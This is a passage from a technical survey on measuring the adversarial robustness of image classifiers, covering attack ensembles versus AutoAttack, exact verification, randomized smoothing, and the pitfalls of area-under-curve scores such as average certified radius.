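Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to use fewer queries when testing whether a new classifier improves on an established one. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if the new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries already lies below the established one's after 12,000, they conclude that one can reject the new classifier without running the other 8,000. This assumes that the established classifier's measured curve is close to its true curve. Otherwise, a stronger attack could lower the established classifier's curve more than the new one's.

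### Comparison with AutoAttack

These are the average indices on the 13 held-out networks. AutoAttack's averages are calculated from the scores that Scionis and colleagues published for each network.

| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble, 4,000 queries | Ensemble, 12,000 queries | Networks where the larger ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.83% | 97.83% | 98.94% | 13 of 13 |
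| ℓ2 | 97.14% | 98.83% | 99.56% | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.23% | 99.29% | 99.57% | 10 of 13 |

AutoAttack has no ℓ0 version in this comparison. The largest ℓ0 ensemble scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out networks.

The comparison method may put AutoAttack at a disadvantage. AutoAttack tests one radius at a time and returns no minimum distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten radii for each network and joined the results with straight lines. Nine of the radii were percentiles of the frontier's distances, and the tenth was the usual reference radius. Robust accuracy curves often end in a long, flattening tail, and a straight line across such a tail lies above the curve.

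For example, replacing the published points between 16/255 and 32/255 with a straight line would add about 0.5/255 to the area for the network that Ding and colleagues trained adversarially at 8/255. With 32/255 as the cutoff, an attack that matched the frontier exactly would then score 97.5% instead of 100%. The error should be smaller with ten well-placed radii, but AutoAttack's average shortfall against the larger ensemble is only 0.3 to 2.4 points.

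The frontier also comes only from the minimum-norm pool. If AutoAttack found a closer adversarial example than the whole pool did, the frontier would stay the same, so missing that example would not count against the ensembles.

Comparing attacks at the reference radius avoids both problems, but it favors AutoAttack, which is designed for a single radius. For CIFAR-10, the reference radii are 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 8/255 in ℓ∞.

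| Norm | Networks where the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

A lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The ensemble's advantage in ℓ2 also appears in robust accuracy, so it is not a product of the straight lines. On one ImageNet network, for example, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, while the ensemble left 15.5%. In ℓ∞, the norm that most robustness research uses, AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the reference radius.

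AutoAttack also used fewer queries on the held-out networks in ℓ∞, between 192 and 6,691 per picture compared with the ensemble's 12,000. The number depends on the network because AutoAttack stops working on a picture once one of its attacks succeeds. AutoAttack is still the better choice for a single ℓ∞ radius, but it would need a separate run at each radius to produce a whole curve, while the ensemble gets every radius from the same set of distances. Scionis and colleagues also use those distances to rank classifiers by a score called the Defense Optimality Index.

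### When the whole pool fails

An attack with an index of 99% comes close to the best result in its pool, but every attack in the pool may find perturbations much larger than the smallest ones. If the pool contained a single attack that found twice the true margin for every input, that attack would define the frontier and score 100%, even though the measured area would be twice the true one. Adding attacks to the pool can reveal such an error, but only a proof can establish a lower bound on the true area.

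The danger is greatest when all the attacks in a pool depend on the same information. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient-based attacks, so it cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients or include steps without usable gradients. They suggest adding gradient-free attacks.

AutoAttack already contains one, but that was not enough for a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere". The defence makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds random noise, and combines predictions from several layers of the network with a rule called CrossMax. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) trained networks with the published code and attacked them at 8/255 in ℓ∞. Rows four to six each add a change to the row above.

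| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Find the examples on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average the gradient over many random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two research teams' attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

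The largest improvement in the attack on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average while searching for adversarial examples, then using those examples against the original network. CrossMax had made the gradients misleading without making the network much more robust. Zhang and colleagues used only 100 images, so each figure could be off by several points, but sampling error cannot explain a 50-point drop. A frontier built from AutoAttack's four attacks would have been 50 points too high at 8/255, and the index would not have revealed the error.

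Zhang and colleagues also ran a test of attack strength that does not require a pool of attacks. They replaced the network's last layer and trained the new one so that every test input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An adequate attack should find one for every input. The attack code from the defence's original evaluation succeeded on only 60% of them, which showed that it was too weak. An attack that passes this test may still miss the smallest perturbation, but failure is clear evidence that the attack is inadequate, even if every other attack in the pool fails too.

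Errors can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The first version of the paper overstated the attack's strength because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured its change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original picture. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's inventors, discovered the mistake. A bug like this would be especially harmful in a pool, because the frontier keeps the smallest reported distance for each input, even if it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues now save the adversarial examples to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original pictures and the original defence.

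## Certified radii and the area from below

Attacks give only upper bounds on margins, but a proof can give a lower bound. The certified radius of an input is a radius within which a proof rules out any change of label. For the same classifier, input and norm,

certified radius ≤ margin ≤ found distance

Averaging over the test inputs preserves this order, so the true area lies between the mean certified radius and the mean found distance. Both can be computed even when the margins are unknown. The same bounds hold for the area under R if misclassified inputs count as zero in all three averages.

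Here are the five inputs from the earlier examples, with attack A's distances and invented certified radii. The proof method failed on the third input, so its certified radius is zero.

| Input | Certified radius | True margin | Found distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Area | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

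Without the third column, we would still know that the area is between 0.24 and 0.51. We can bound M at a single radius in the same way. Three certified radii and all five found distances exceed 0.1, so M(0.1) is between 60% and 100%. Two certified radii and two found distances exceed 0.3, so M(0.3) is exactly 40%.

The gap between the two curves at a given radius is the fraction of inputs that no attack has broken and no proof covers, so it is unknown whether the model is robust on them at that radius. A better attack lowers the upper curve and a better proof raises the lower one, but testing more inputs would not close the gap.

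### Computing exact distances

For small networks, a solver can close the gap completely. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, worked with networks built from ReLUs, units that output y = max(x, 0) for an input x. Such a network is linear except that each unit can be on or off. If x is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, four linear constraints and a switch a, which is either 0 or 1, describe the unit exactly:

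y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

The constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0 and to equal x when a = 1. The solver then looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies all the constraints and changes the label, or proves that none exists within ε.

Each ReLU that can switch on or off can double the number of cases. Marro and Lombardi (2023) proved in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ radius is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network. Tjeng and colleagues kept the problem manageable by first proving that most units cannot switch within the allowed radius. In one MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, an average of 121 remained undecided at a radius of 0.1, and the solver needed about 3.5 seconds per picture.

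They obtained exact robust accuracies for four networks of this design. The table compares these with results from PGD and an earlier proof method. Each network was trained for the radius in its row, so the rows do not form a single curve.

| ℓ∞ radius | Proved by the earlier method | Exact | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
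| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

PGD was nearly exact at 0.1 but almost 10 points too high at 0.4. Tjeng and colleagues found that it mostly missed adversarial examples for pictures whose margin was only slightly below the tested radius. They point out that someone could exploit this by training a network to have many margins just below that radius, so that it looks robust to PGD. Testing at several radii offers some protection, since PGD may well break the same pictures at the next larger radius.

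### How far attacks are from the exact distances

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) checked Carlini and Wagner's attack against a different exact solver, Reluplex, in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They targeted each of the nine wrong labels for ten MNIST images, giving 90 searches per network and norm. In ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches for an ordinary network with 72 hidden units and 81 for an adversarially trained version.

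In the searches that finished, the attack's ℓ∞ distances were within about 12% of the exact ones on average, but in many cases the exact distance was 30% or 40% shorter. In those cases, the attack's first steps had led away from the closest adversarial example, and it had ended at a more distant one. Starting the attack from random nearby points did not help much.

The solver finished the same 35 searches for both networks. In these searches, adversarial training raised the average exact distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The attack gave 0.042 and 0.18, a factor of 4.3. It overestimated the distance by a similar proportion for both networks, so its errors hardly affected the comparison. However, 35 searches on one small network design are weak evidence that this is typical.

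In a much larger test, Marro and Lombardi trained nine small networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and attacked over 2,200 pictures from each data set in ℓ∞. For each picture, they kept the smallest distance found by seven attacks, one of which only adds random noise. They then computed exact distances with Tjeng and colleagues' solver. The whole process took about 45,000 core-hours.

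The attacks overestimated the mean distance, which equals the area, by 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. Within each network, the attack distances and the exact distances were almost perfectly correlated (R² above 0.99 on average). Marro and Lombardi argue that an attack with a constant error of 10% would be as useful as an exact one for many purposes, because one could correct for the error. But the error on MNIST had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across networks, so a single correction factor would leave some error in each area.

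These results may overstate how well the attacks work. Marro and Lombardi excluded the cases in which the solver did not reach a proven optimum, on average 12% for MNIST and 16% for CIFAR-10, and attacks may do worse on those cases. They also tested no networks with a defence that makes gradients misleading, such as "Ensemble everything everywhere".

Exact distances also give the whole margin curve. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn study how the largest safe radius varies across inputs, which gives the same information as the curve. They found that for most adversarially trained networks these radii do not follow a log-normal distribution. For some networks trained on CIFAR images or traffic signs, the computation needed for verification limited how precisely they could determine the distribution.

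### When proofs fall short

Faster proof methods are inexact. They follow upper and lower bounds on each unit's value through the network, and any looseness in one layer's bounds carries over to the next, so the certified radius is valid but often small. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares such bounds with the distances found by an attack on 100 pictures per network. It measures ℓ∞ distance to a randomly chosen wrong label, which can be larger than the margin because another wrong label may be closer.

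| Network | Best certified bound | Exact | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 20 units | 0.0319 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 units | 0.0246 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0339 | unknown | 0.1291 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0082 | unknown | 0.1303 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0013 | unknown | 0.0218 |

On the two smallest networks, the attack overestimated the exact distance by 4% and 19%, while the best certified bound was less than half the exact distance. Most of the gap between the attack and the bound therefore came from the bound being loose. On the 4-layer network, the attack's distance is 16 times the certified one, and it is not known where the exact distance lies between them.

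A network can also have a higher certified area only because it is easier to verify. Tjeng and colleagues tested an MNIST network for which the solver often ran out of time. They then set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Proved robust at 0.1 | Not broken at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.82% | 69.19% | 85.64% |
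| Small weights removed | 95.78% | 81.74% | 84.97% |

Removing the weights raised the share of pictures proved robust by more than 12 points, but the solver also found adversarial examples for slightly more pictures than before. True robustness could therefore have changed by anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 16, though someone who saw only the proved figures would have concluded that the network had become much more robust.

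### Randomized smoothing

The proof method that scales best to large networks is randomized smoothing, which does not look inside the network. It replaces a classifier f with a smoothed classifier g, which returns the label that f gives most often when someone adds Gaussian noise to the input. To certify one input, one proceeds as follows:

1. Run f on a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common label.
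2. Run f on N new noisy copies and count how often this label appears.
3. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on the label's true probability, usually with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, report an ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

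The proof works because a small shift of the input moves the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the share with a given label cannot change quickly. A linear classifier with two labels shows where the formula comes from. If an input's ℓ2 margin is m, the noise leaves it on the same side of the boundary with probability Φ(m/σ), and substituting this for p gives a radius of exactly m. For other classifiers, the true margin of g may be larger than the certified radius.

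The simple formula uses only the probability of the most common label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) also discusses a version that uses the probabilities of the top two labels, p₁ and p₂, and gives a radius of σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))/2. If these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, the radius is 0.51σ, while the simple formula certifies no radius because 0.4 is below 1/2. The longer formula requires confidence bounds for several labels at once, which makes each bound looser.

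The certificates hold for the smoothed classifier g, not for the original network f. An area certified for g can therefore exceed the area that an attack measures for f, so comparing the two would be a mistake. To bracket the area for g, one has to attack g as well. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which at 99.9% confidence could affect about ten certificates in 10,000.

The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all N noisy copies get the same label, the confidence bound is only p = α^(1/N), where α is the permitted risk of error. Setting α = 0.001 gives the following caps on the radius.

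| Noisy copies per input | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying 50,000 ImageNet pictures with up to 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Seferis, Wu and colleagues argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples can be enough with little loss.

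With few samples, a summary of the radii may reflect the cap rather than the classifier. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports median certified radii of 0.456, 0.913 and 1.826 for one model at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. At 200 samples and 99.9% confidence, the cap is 1.826σ, which gives these three values. Any model would have the same median if at least half of the inputs each kept the same label under all 200 noise samples.

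### Average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of the certified radii over a test set, counting inputs that g mislabels or abstains on as zero. By the same argument as for margins, it equals the area under the certified accuracy curve, which shows the fraction of inputs that are correctly labelled and certified beyond each radius. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on noisy pictures with σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.562. Joining their published points with straight lines gives an area of 0.564.

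Average certified radius (ACR) became a standard way to compare training methods for randomized smoothing after 2020. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten of the papers adapted the model and claimed the best results so far, and seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR.

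Their theorem concerns a classifier that gives every input the most common label. With K classes, this label is correct for at least 1/K of the inputs. The noise never changes it, so each of these inputs gets the largest radius the budget allows:

ACR ≥ (1/K) · σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1 and the right-hand side grows without limit, so a large enough budget can give this useless classifier an arbitrarily high ACR.

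But the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, the constant classifier's ACR is only 0.38. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ samples per picture to match the 0.844 of the best trained network in the paper. The problem matters more in practice with two classes. In Sun and colleagues' example, σ is 1, both classes are equally common, and a second classifier assigns the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every input. The last row comes from the same formulas.

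| Samples per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | about 1.9 | about 1.3 |

The smoothed version of the second classifier is always right, and the constant classifier is wrong half the time. Yet the constant classifier has the higher ACR in three of the four rows, and the ranking reverses twice as the budget grows.

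### Easy inputs and hard inputs

The second classifier loses because the radius rises steeply as p approaches 1.

| p | Radius | Increase in radius per 0.001 increase in p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.0025σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 0.0057σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 0.038σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 0.30σ |

With the standard budget, raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 for an easy input adds as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 for a hard one. An improvement that leaves p below 0.5 adds nothing. Sun and colleagues found that, compared with plain training on noisy images, the leading training methods left more CIFAR-10 images with p near 1 but also more with p near 0.

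To test whether focusing on easy inputs was enough to raise the ACR, they made three changes to plain noise training. They discarded pictures with low p partway through training, showed the network pictures with a large certified radius more often, and searched for noise that would fool the network on easy pictures. The discarding shrank the CIFAR-10 training set to 91%, 80% and 58% of its original size for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. CAT-RS previously had the highest ACR.

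| σ | Plain noise training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.562 | 0.564 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.757 | 0.760 |
| 1 | 0.534 | 0.815 | 0.844 |

The first two wins are too small to mean much. Over three repeated runs at σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues' method averaged 0.561, slightly below CAT-RS. But a tie is enough for their argument, because matching years of specialised methods in this way suggests that ACR rewards attention to easy inputs. On ImageNet, their method achieved between 85% and 97% of the best method's improvement over plain noise training.

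The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 show the cost.

| ℓ2 radius | Plain noise training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7% | 62.3% | 59.3% |
| 0.25 | 57.6% | 56.8% | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 45.7% | 50.5% | 49.6% |
| 1 | 23.7% | 38.5% | 38.9% |
| 1.75 | 4.8% | 20.6% | 23.0% |

The method with the highest ACR correctly labels 9.4 percentage points fewer pictures than plain noise training. Discarding hard pictures does not seem to be the main reason. In a separate comparison at σ = 0.5, discarding alone raised the ACR from 0.525 to 0.627 and improved certified accuracy at every published radius. But at σ = 1, it lowered accuracy at radius zero from 51.5% to 46.8%.

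### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues recommend that, if everyone uses the same budget, researchers report the best certified accuracy at each radius, choosing σ separately for each. If budgets differ, they recommend publishing the distribution of p, estimated with many samples. One classifier is then better than another if, for every threshold from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of its inputs has a p above that threshold, though often neither classifier will meet this condition.

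The distribution of p lets others calculate results for their own budget without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 samples and 99% confidence requires a p of at least 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 31.6% of the pictures reach this value, so that is the expected certified accuracy. At a fixed σ, a larger p always means a larger radius, so the distribution contains the same information as the certified accuracy curve, and the proposal drops only the area under it.

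Some newer work still uses the area. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) evaluates models that represent facts as points in space, and reports ACR divided by σ because the suitable amount of noise depends on the model's scale. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses each method's noise level to maximize the area under its certified accuracy curve, but compares the methods at individual radii. It uses the abbreviation ACR differently, for certified accuracy at a single radius.

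### Which objections apply to areas measured by attacks

The steep rise near p = 1 is specific to smoothing. An attack measures distances directly, and on CIFAR-10 no distance it finds can exceed 55.4, the ℓ2 diameter of the input space, whatever the budget. Unlike a larger sampling budget, which raises the area, a larger attack budget can only lower it. It can still change a ranking, as it did with the Mixing model.

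The steepness is also less of a problem if distance is what matters. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 guarantees a larger radius, and ACR counts each unit of radius equally, just as the area under a margin curve counts each unit of margin equally. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that such improvements on easy inputs are not necessarily easy to achieve.

However, easy inputs can dominate any average of distances. In the five-input example, raising the largest margin from 1.0 to 1.5 adds 0.1 to the area. Doubling the three smallest margins (0.1, 0.2 and 0.2) also adds 0.1, although it protects three inputs that were vulnerable to small changes instead of one that was already safe. If the area were measured only up to a cutoff of 0.5, only the second change would increase it.

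## Cutoffs, normalisation and versions of the area score

The cutoff is the largest radius that an area score covers, and it can affect which of two classifiers scores higher. The area under the margin curve up to a cutoff c is E[min(m, c)], the average of the margin m when every margin above c is counted as c.

We can compare the classifier from the five-input example, whose margins are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, with one that has a margin of 0.3 on every input.

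| Cutoff | Area, uneven margins | Area, all margins 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The classifier with even margins has the larger area at every cutoff between 0.1 and 0.5. The two areas are equal at 0.5, and the classifier with uneven margins has the larger area at higher cutoffs. Both rankings are valid because each classifier is more robust at some radii. At a radius of 0.25, the even classifier keeps all five labels and the uneven one keeps two. At 0.4, the even classifier keeps none and the uneven one still keeps two.

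Some scores have a cutoff that nobody chose directly. AUREC ends at the largest distance on the attack frontier, so it covers a different range for each classifier. In an ACR, the number of noisy samples limits how large the radii can be.

### How large a change is too large

A sensible cutoff excludes changes so large that the correct label may no longer apply. The distances between pictures of different classes give a sense of scale. Risse and colleagues measured these distances in several data sets, and these are the smallest ℓ∞ distances they found, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

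| Data set | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 0.44 (112/255) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 0.18 (46/255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.135 (34/255) |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.035 (9/255) |

An ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 is a very different test on MNIST than on traffic signs. Risse and colleagues concluded that on CIFAR-10, any classifier must trade accuracy against robustness at radii of about 0.25 and above, because changes of that size can turn a picture of one class into a picture of another.

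The conflict begins at half the distance between two images of different classes. If two such CIFAR-10 images are 0.27 apart, the image halfway between them is 0.135 from each, and any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of the two. No classifier can therefore be correct and robust on both images at a radius of 0.135. For traffic signs, the limit is about 9/255, just above the customary 8/255.

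At that radius the conflict affects only the closest pair, so it lowers the maximum possible robust accuracy by one picture in 10,000. The maximum falls further as the radius reaches half the distance between more pairs. A perfect curve is therefore impossible from half the smallest distance onwards, but a good classifier may still have most of its curve beyond that point. The limit also depends on the sample, since adding pictures can reduce the smallest distance but never increase it.

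Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, chose cutoffs by looking at altered CIFAR-10 pictures instead. They judged that a change becomes visible beyond 16/255 and that a person can no longer recognise the class beyond 30/255, so they reported the area up to each value. Both cutoffs are below 34/255, where the closest pair comes into conflict. However, they relied on their own impression of the pictures, and they used the same two values for CIFAR-100.

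### Weights and credits

A cutoff is a simple way of weighting radii: every radius up to c counts equally and every larger one counts for nothing. McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, start from a more general form, which they take from research in cognitive science. In the notation used here, it is

score = ∫ w(ε) h(ε) dε

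where w(ε) is the weight of each radius and h(ε) is whatever counts as performance there. If the weights add up to 1, one can read them as the probability that an attacker is limited to each radius, and the score is the expected performance.

When h is the robust accuracy R, exchanging the integrals as before gives the average of a credit for each input:

∫ w(ε) R(ε) dε = E[W(m)], where W(m) = ∫₀ᵐ w(ε) dε

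Misclassified inputs again have margin m = 0. With equal weights up to c, the credit is min(m, c). With all the weight on a single radius, the credit is 1 if the margin exceeds that radius and 0 otherwise, and the score is ordinary robust accuracy. Choosing the weights therefore means deciding how much credit to give a margin of each size.

Giving every radius equal weight is also a choice. If an attacker has no reason to keep changes small, they will always use the largest radius available, and only the height of the curve at that radius matters. Averaging over radii makes more sense when attackers face different limits, or when nobody knows the limit.

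Most published scores fit this form.

| Score | Weight of each radius | What counts at that radius |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | all on one radius | R(ε) |
| Adversarial frequency | all on one radius | 1 − M(ε) |
| Area under the accuracy curve | 1/c up to c | R(ε) |
| Area normalised by clean accuracy | 1/c up to c | R(ε)/R(0) |
| Accuracy-Robustness Area | equal | R(ε) minus chance, if positive |
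| Expected viable performance | equal | R(ε), if at least a threshold τ |
| Adversarial hypervolume | 1/c up to c | average lead of the correct label |

### Frequency and severity

Bastani and colleagues summarise the part of the distribution below a chosen radius ε with two numbers. The adversarial frequency φ is the fraction of inputs with a margin of at most ε, or 1 − M(ε). The adversarial severity μ is the average margin of those inputs, so a smaller value is worse. The two numbers are meant to distinguish a network that fails often but only after changes close to ε from one that fails rarely but after tiny changes.

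Together, the two numbers give the area up to a cutoff c = ε. A fraction φ of the inputs has an average margin of μ, and each of the others counts as c:

E[min(m, c)] = φμ + (1 − φ)c

Severity can mislead when read alone. Suppose two inputs have margins of 5/255 and 19/255 and the limit is 20/255. The severity is 12/255. If the larger margin rises to 25/255, the severity becomes 5/255, which looks much worse although no margin has shrunk.

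Something similar may have happened when Bastani and colleagues retrained an MNIST network on examples from their own attack. The last column follows from the formula above, and distances are in steps of 1/255.

| Network | Frequency at 20 | Severity | Area up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.15% | 12.4 | 19.46 |
| Retrained once | 5.40% | 12.2 | 19.58 |
| Retrained twice | 5.03% | 11.7 | 19.58 |

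Retraining made failures rarer, but the remaining failures were on average closer to the original pictures. The area rose with the first round of retraining and hardly changed with the second.

All these numbers depend on the attack. Bastani and colleagues used the same method to estimate a frequency of 61.5% at 20/255 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which would leave more than a third of the pictures safe. Bouniot and colleagues found that PGD reduced the accuracy of a different ordinary CIFAR-10 network to 0.02% at only 8/255.

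### Dividing by the cutoff

The area under the accuracy curve (AUAC), which Bouniot and colleagues proposed, is

AUAC = (1/c) ∫₀ᶜ R(ε) dε

Dividing the area by the cutoff c turns it from a distance into an average robust accuracy between 0 and 1. The score is then easier to read, but scores with different cutoffs are still not comparable. One network's score fell from 44.26% to 29.69% when the cutoff rose from 16/255 to 30/255, because its curve is lower at the added radii.

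The cutoff also affected which training setting ranked first. Bouniot and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with an extra loss term that keeps its outputs for original and altered pictures close together. A parameter σ controls how the term measures closeness. The table gives their results under PGD for five values of σ, and the last column is calculated from the other two scores.

| σ | AUAC up to 16/255 | AUAC up to 30/255 | Average accuracy from 16/255 to 30/255 |
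|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 36.44% | 25.32% | 12.6% |
| 0.1 | 39.94% | 28.16% | 14.7% |
| 1 | 44.26% | 29.69% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 44.69% | 28.09% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 44.38% | 27.11% | 7.4% |

The best setting is σ = 10 with the smaller cutoff and σ = 1 with the larger one, while σ = 0.1 moves from fourth place to second. With scores at two cutoffs, a reader can calculate the average height of each curve between them, which shows where the settings differ.

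On CIFAR-100, the ranking also depended on the attack. For networks trained at 8/255 and scored up to 16/255, Bouniot and colleagues' method got 29.69% under PGD, and an earlier method, ATDA, got 28.59%. Under a minimum-norm attack, ATDA scored higher, with 30.15% to their method's 27.80%.

The lower end of the range is also a choice. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) computes an area under the robust accuracy curve from ℓ∞ radii of 0.05 to 0.35 in steps of 0.05, and describes the score as an established metric. The score excludes clean accuracy and all radii below 0.05 (about 13/255). On CIFAR-10, that range would leave out the customary radius of 8/255 and include several radii beyond the point where the closest classes conflict.

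### Dividing by clean accuracy

A more accurate classifier has a head start in any area under R. Cinà and colleagues consider comparisons of this area unfair when the classifiers start at different accuracies. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, divide the head start out:

normalised area = (1/(c · R(0))) ∫₀ᶜ R(ε) dε

Consider two classifiers whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero at a radius of 0.3, one from 90% and the other from 60%. The areas are 0.9 × 0.3/2 = 0.135 and 0.6 × 0.3/2 = 0.09. Dividing each area by the classifier's initial accuracy times 0.3 gives 0.5 for both. This normalised score reflects the fact that both lose the same share of their accuracy at each radius, but it omits the difference in their actual accuracy, which at a radius of 0.15 is 45% for one and 30% for the other.

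An attack's success rate on correctly classified inputs, 1 − R(ε)/R(0), applies the same normalisation at a single radius. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers success rates to robust accuracy because models differ in clean accuracy. The normalised area is 1 minus the average of these success rates over all radii up to c.

The weakness of the normalised area is that it averages over only the inputs each classifier labels correctly, so more mistakes can raise it. In the five-input example with a cutoff of 1, the normalised area is 0.4. If the classifier mislabelled the three inputs with the smallest margins and nothing else changed, the ordinary area would fall to 0.3, but the normalised area would rise to (0.5 + 1.0)/2 = 0.75. A classifier that gives every input the same label gets the maximum of 1. A comparison of two classifiers could instead average over only the inputs that both label correctly,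 so that both are measured on the same inputs, but it would leave out all the others.

Another option is to divide by a fixed number. *ARB4WM* (2026) tests world models, which predict how an environment responds to actions, and plots their task scores against the perturbation radius. It calls its score "clean-normalized", but the divisor is a constant for each benchmark, 1,000 for one set of control tasks and 1 for success rates on another. This puts the benchmarks on a common scale and keeps the differences in clean performance. With a constant of 1, the two straight-line classifiers would score 0.45 and 0.30, the same as their AUAC.

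The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues measures how far a classifier's curve lies below the highest curve in a set of models at each radius, so the result can change when someone adds a model to the set.

### Digits, objects and fused pictures

Kunhardt and colleagues used their normalised area to test whether some kinds of images or tasks lead to more robust networks. They trained networks on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 objects, enlarging the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and giving them three colour channels so that the same network could process both. They also made fused images by averaging an MNIST image with a CIFAR-10 image, pixel by pixel. They trained some networks to name the digit in these images and others to name the object, so the task changed while the images stayed nearly the same.

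For each combination of data, task and network design, they trained 20 networks from different starting weights, using the same 20 sets across conditions. They attacked the networks with FGSM at nine ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.3 and joined the accuracies with straight lines. These are the average scores after full training for two of the three designs, a deep network (ResNet50) and a network with one hidden layer.

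| Pictures and task | ResNet50 | One hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 0.572 | 0.313 |
| CIFAR-10, objects | 0.139 | 0.034 |
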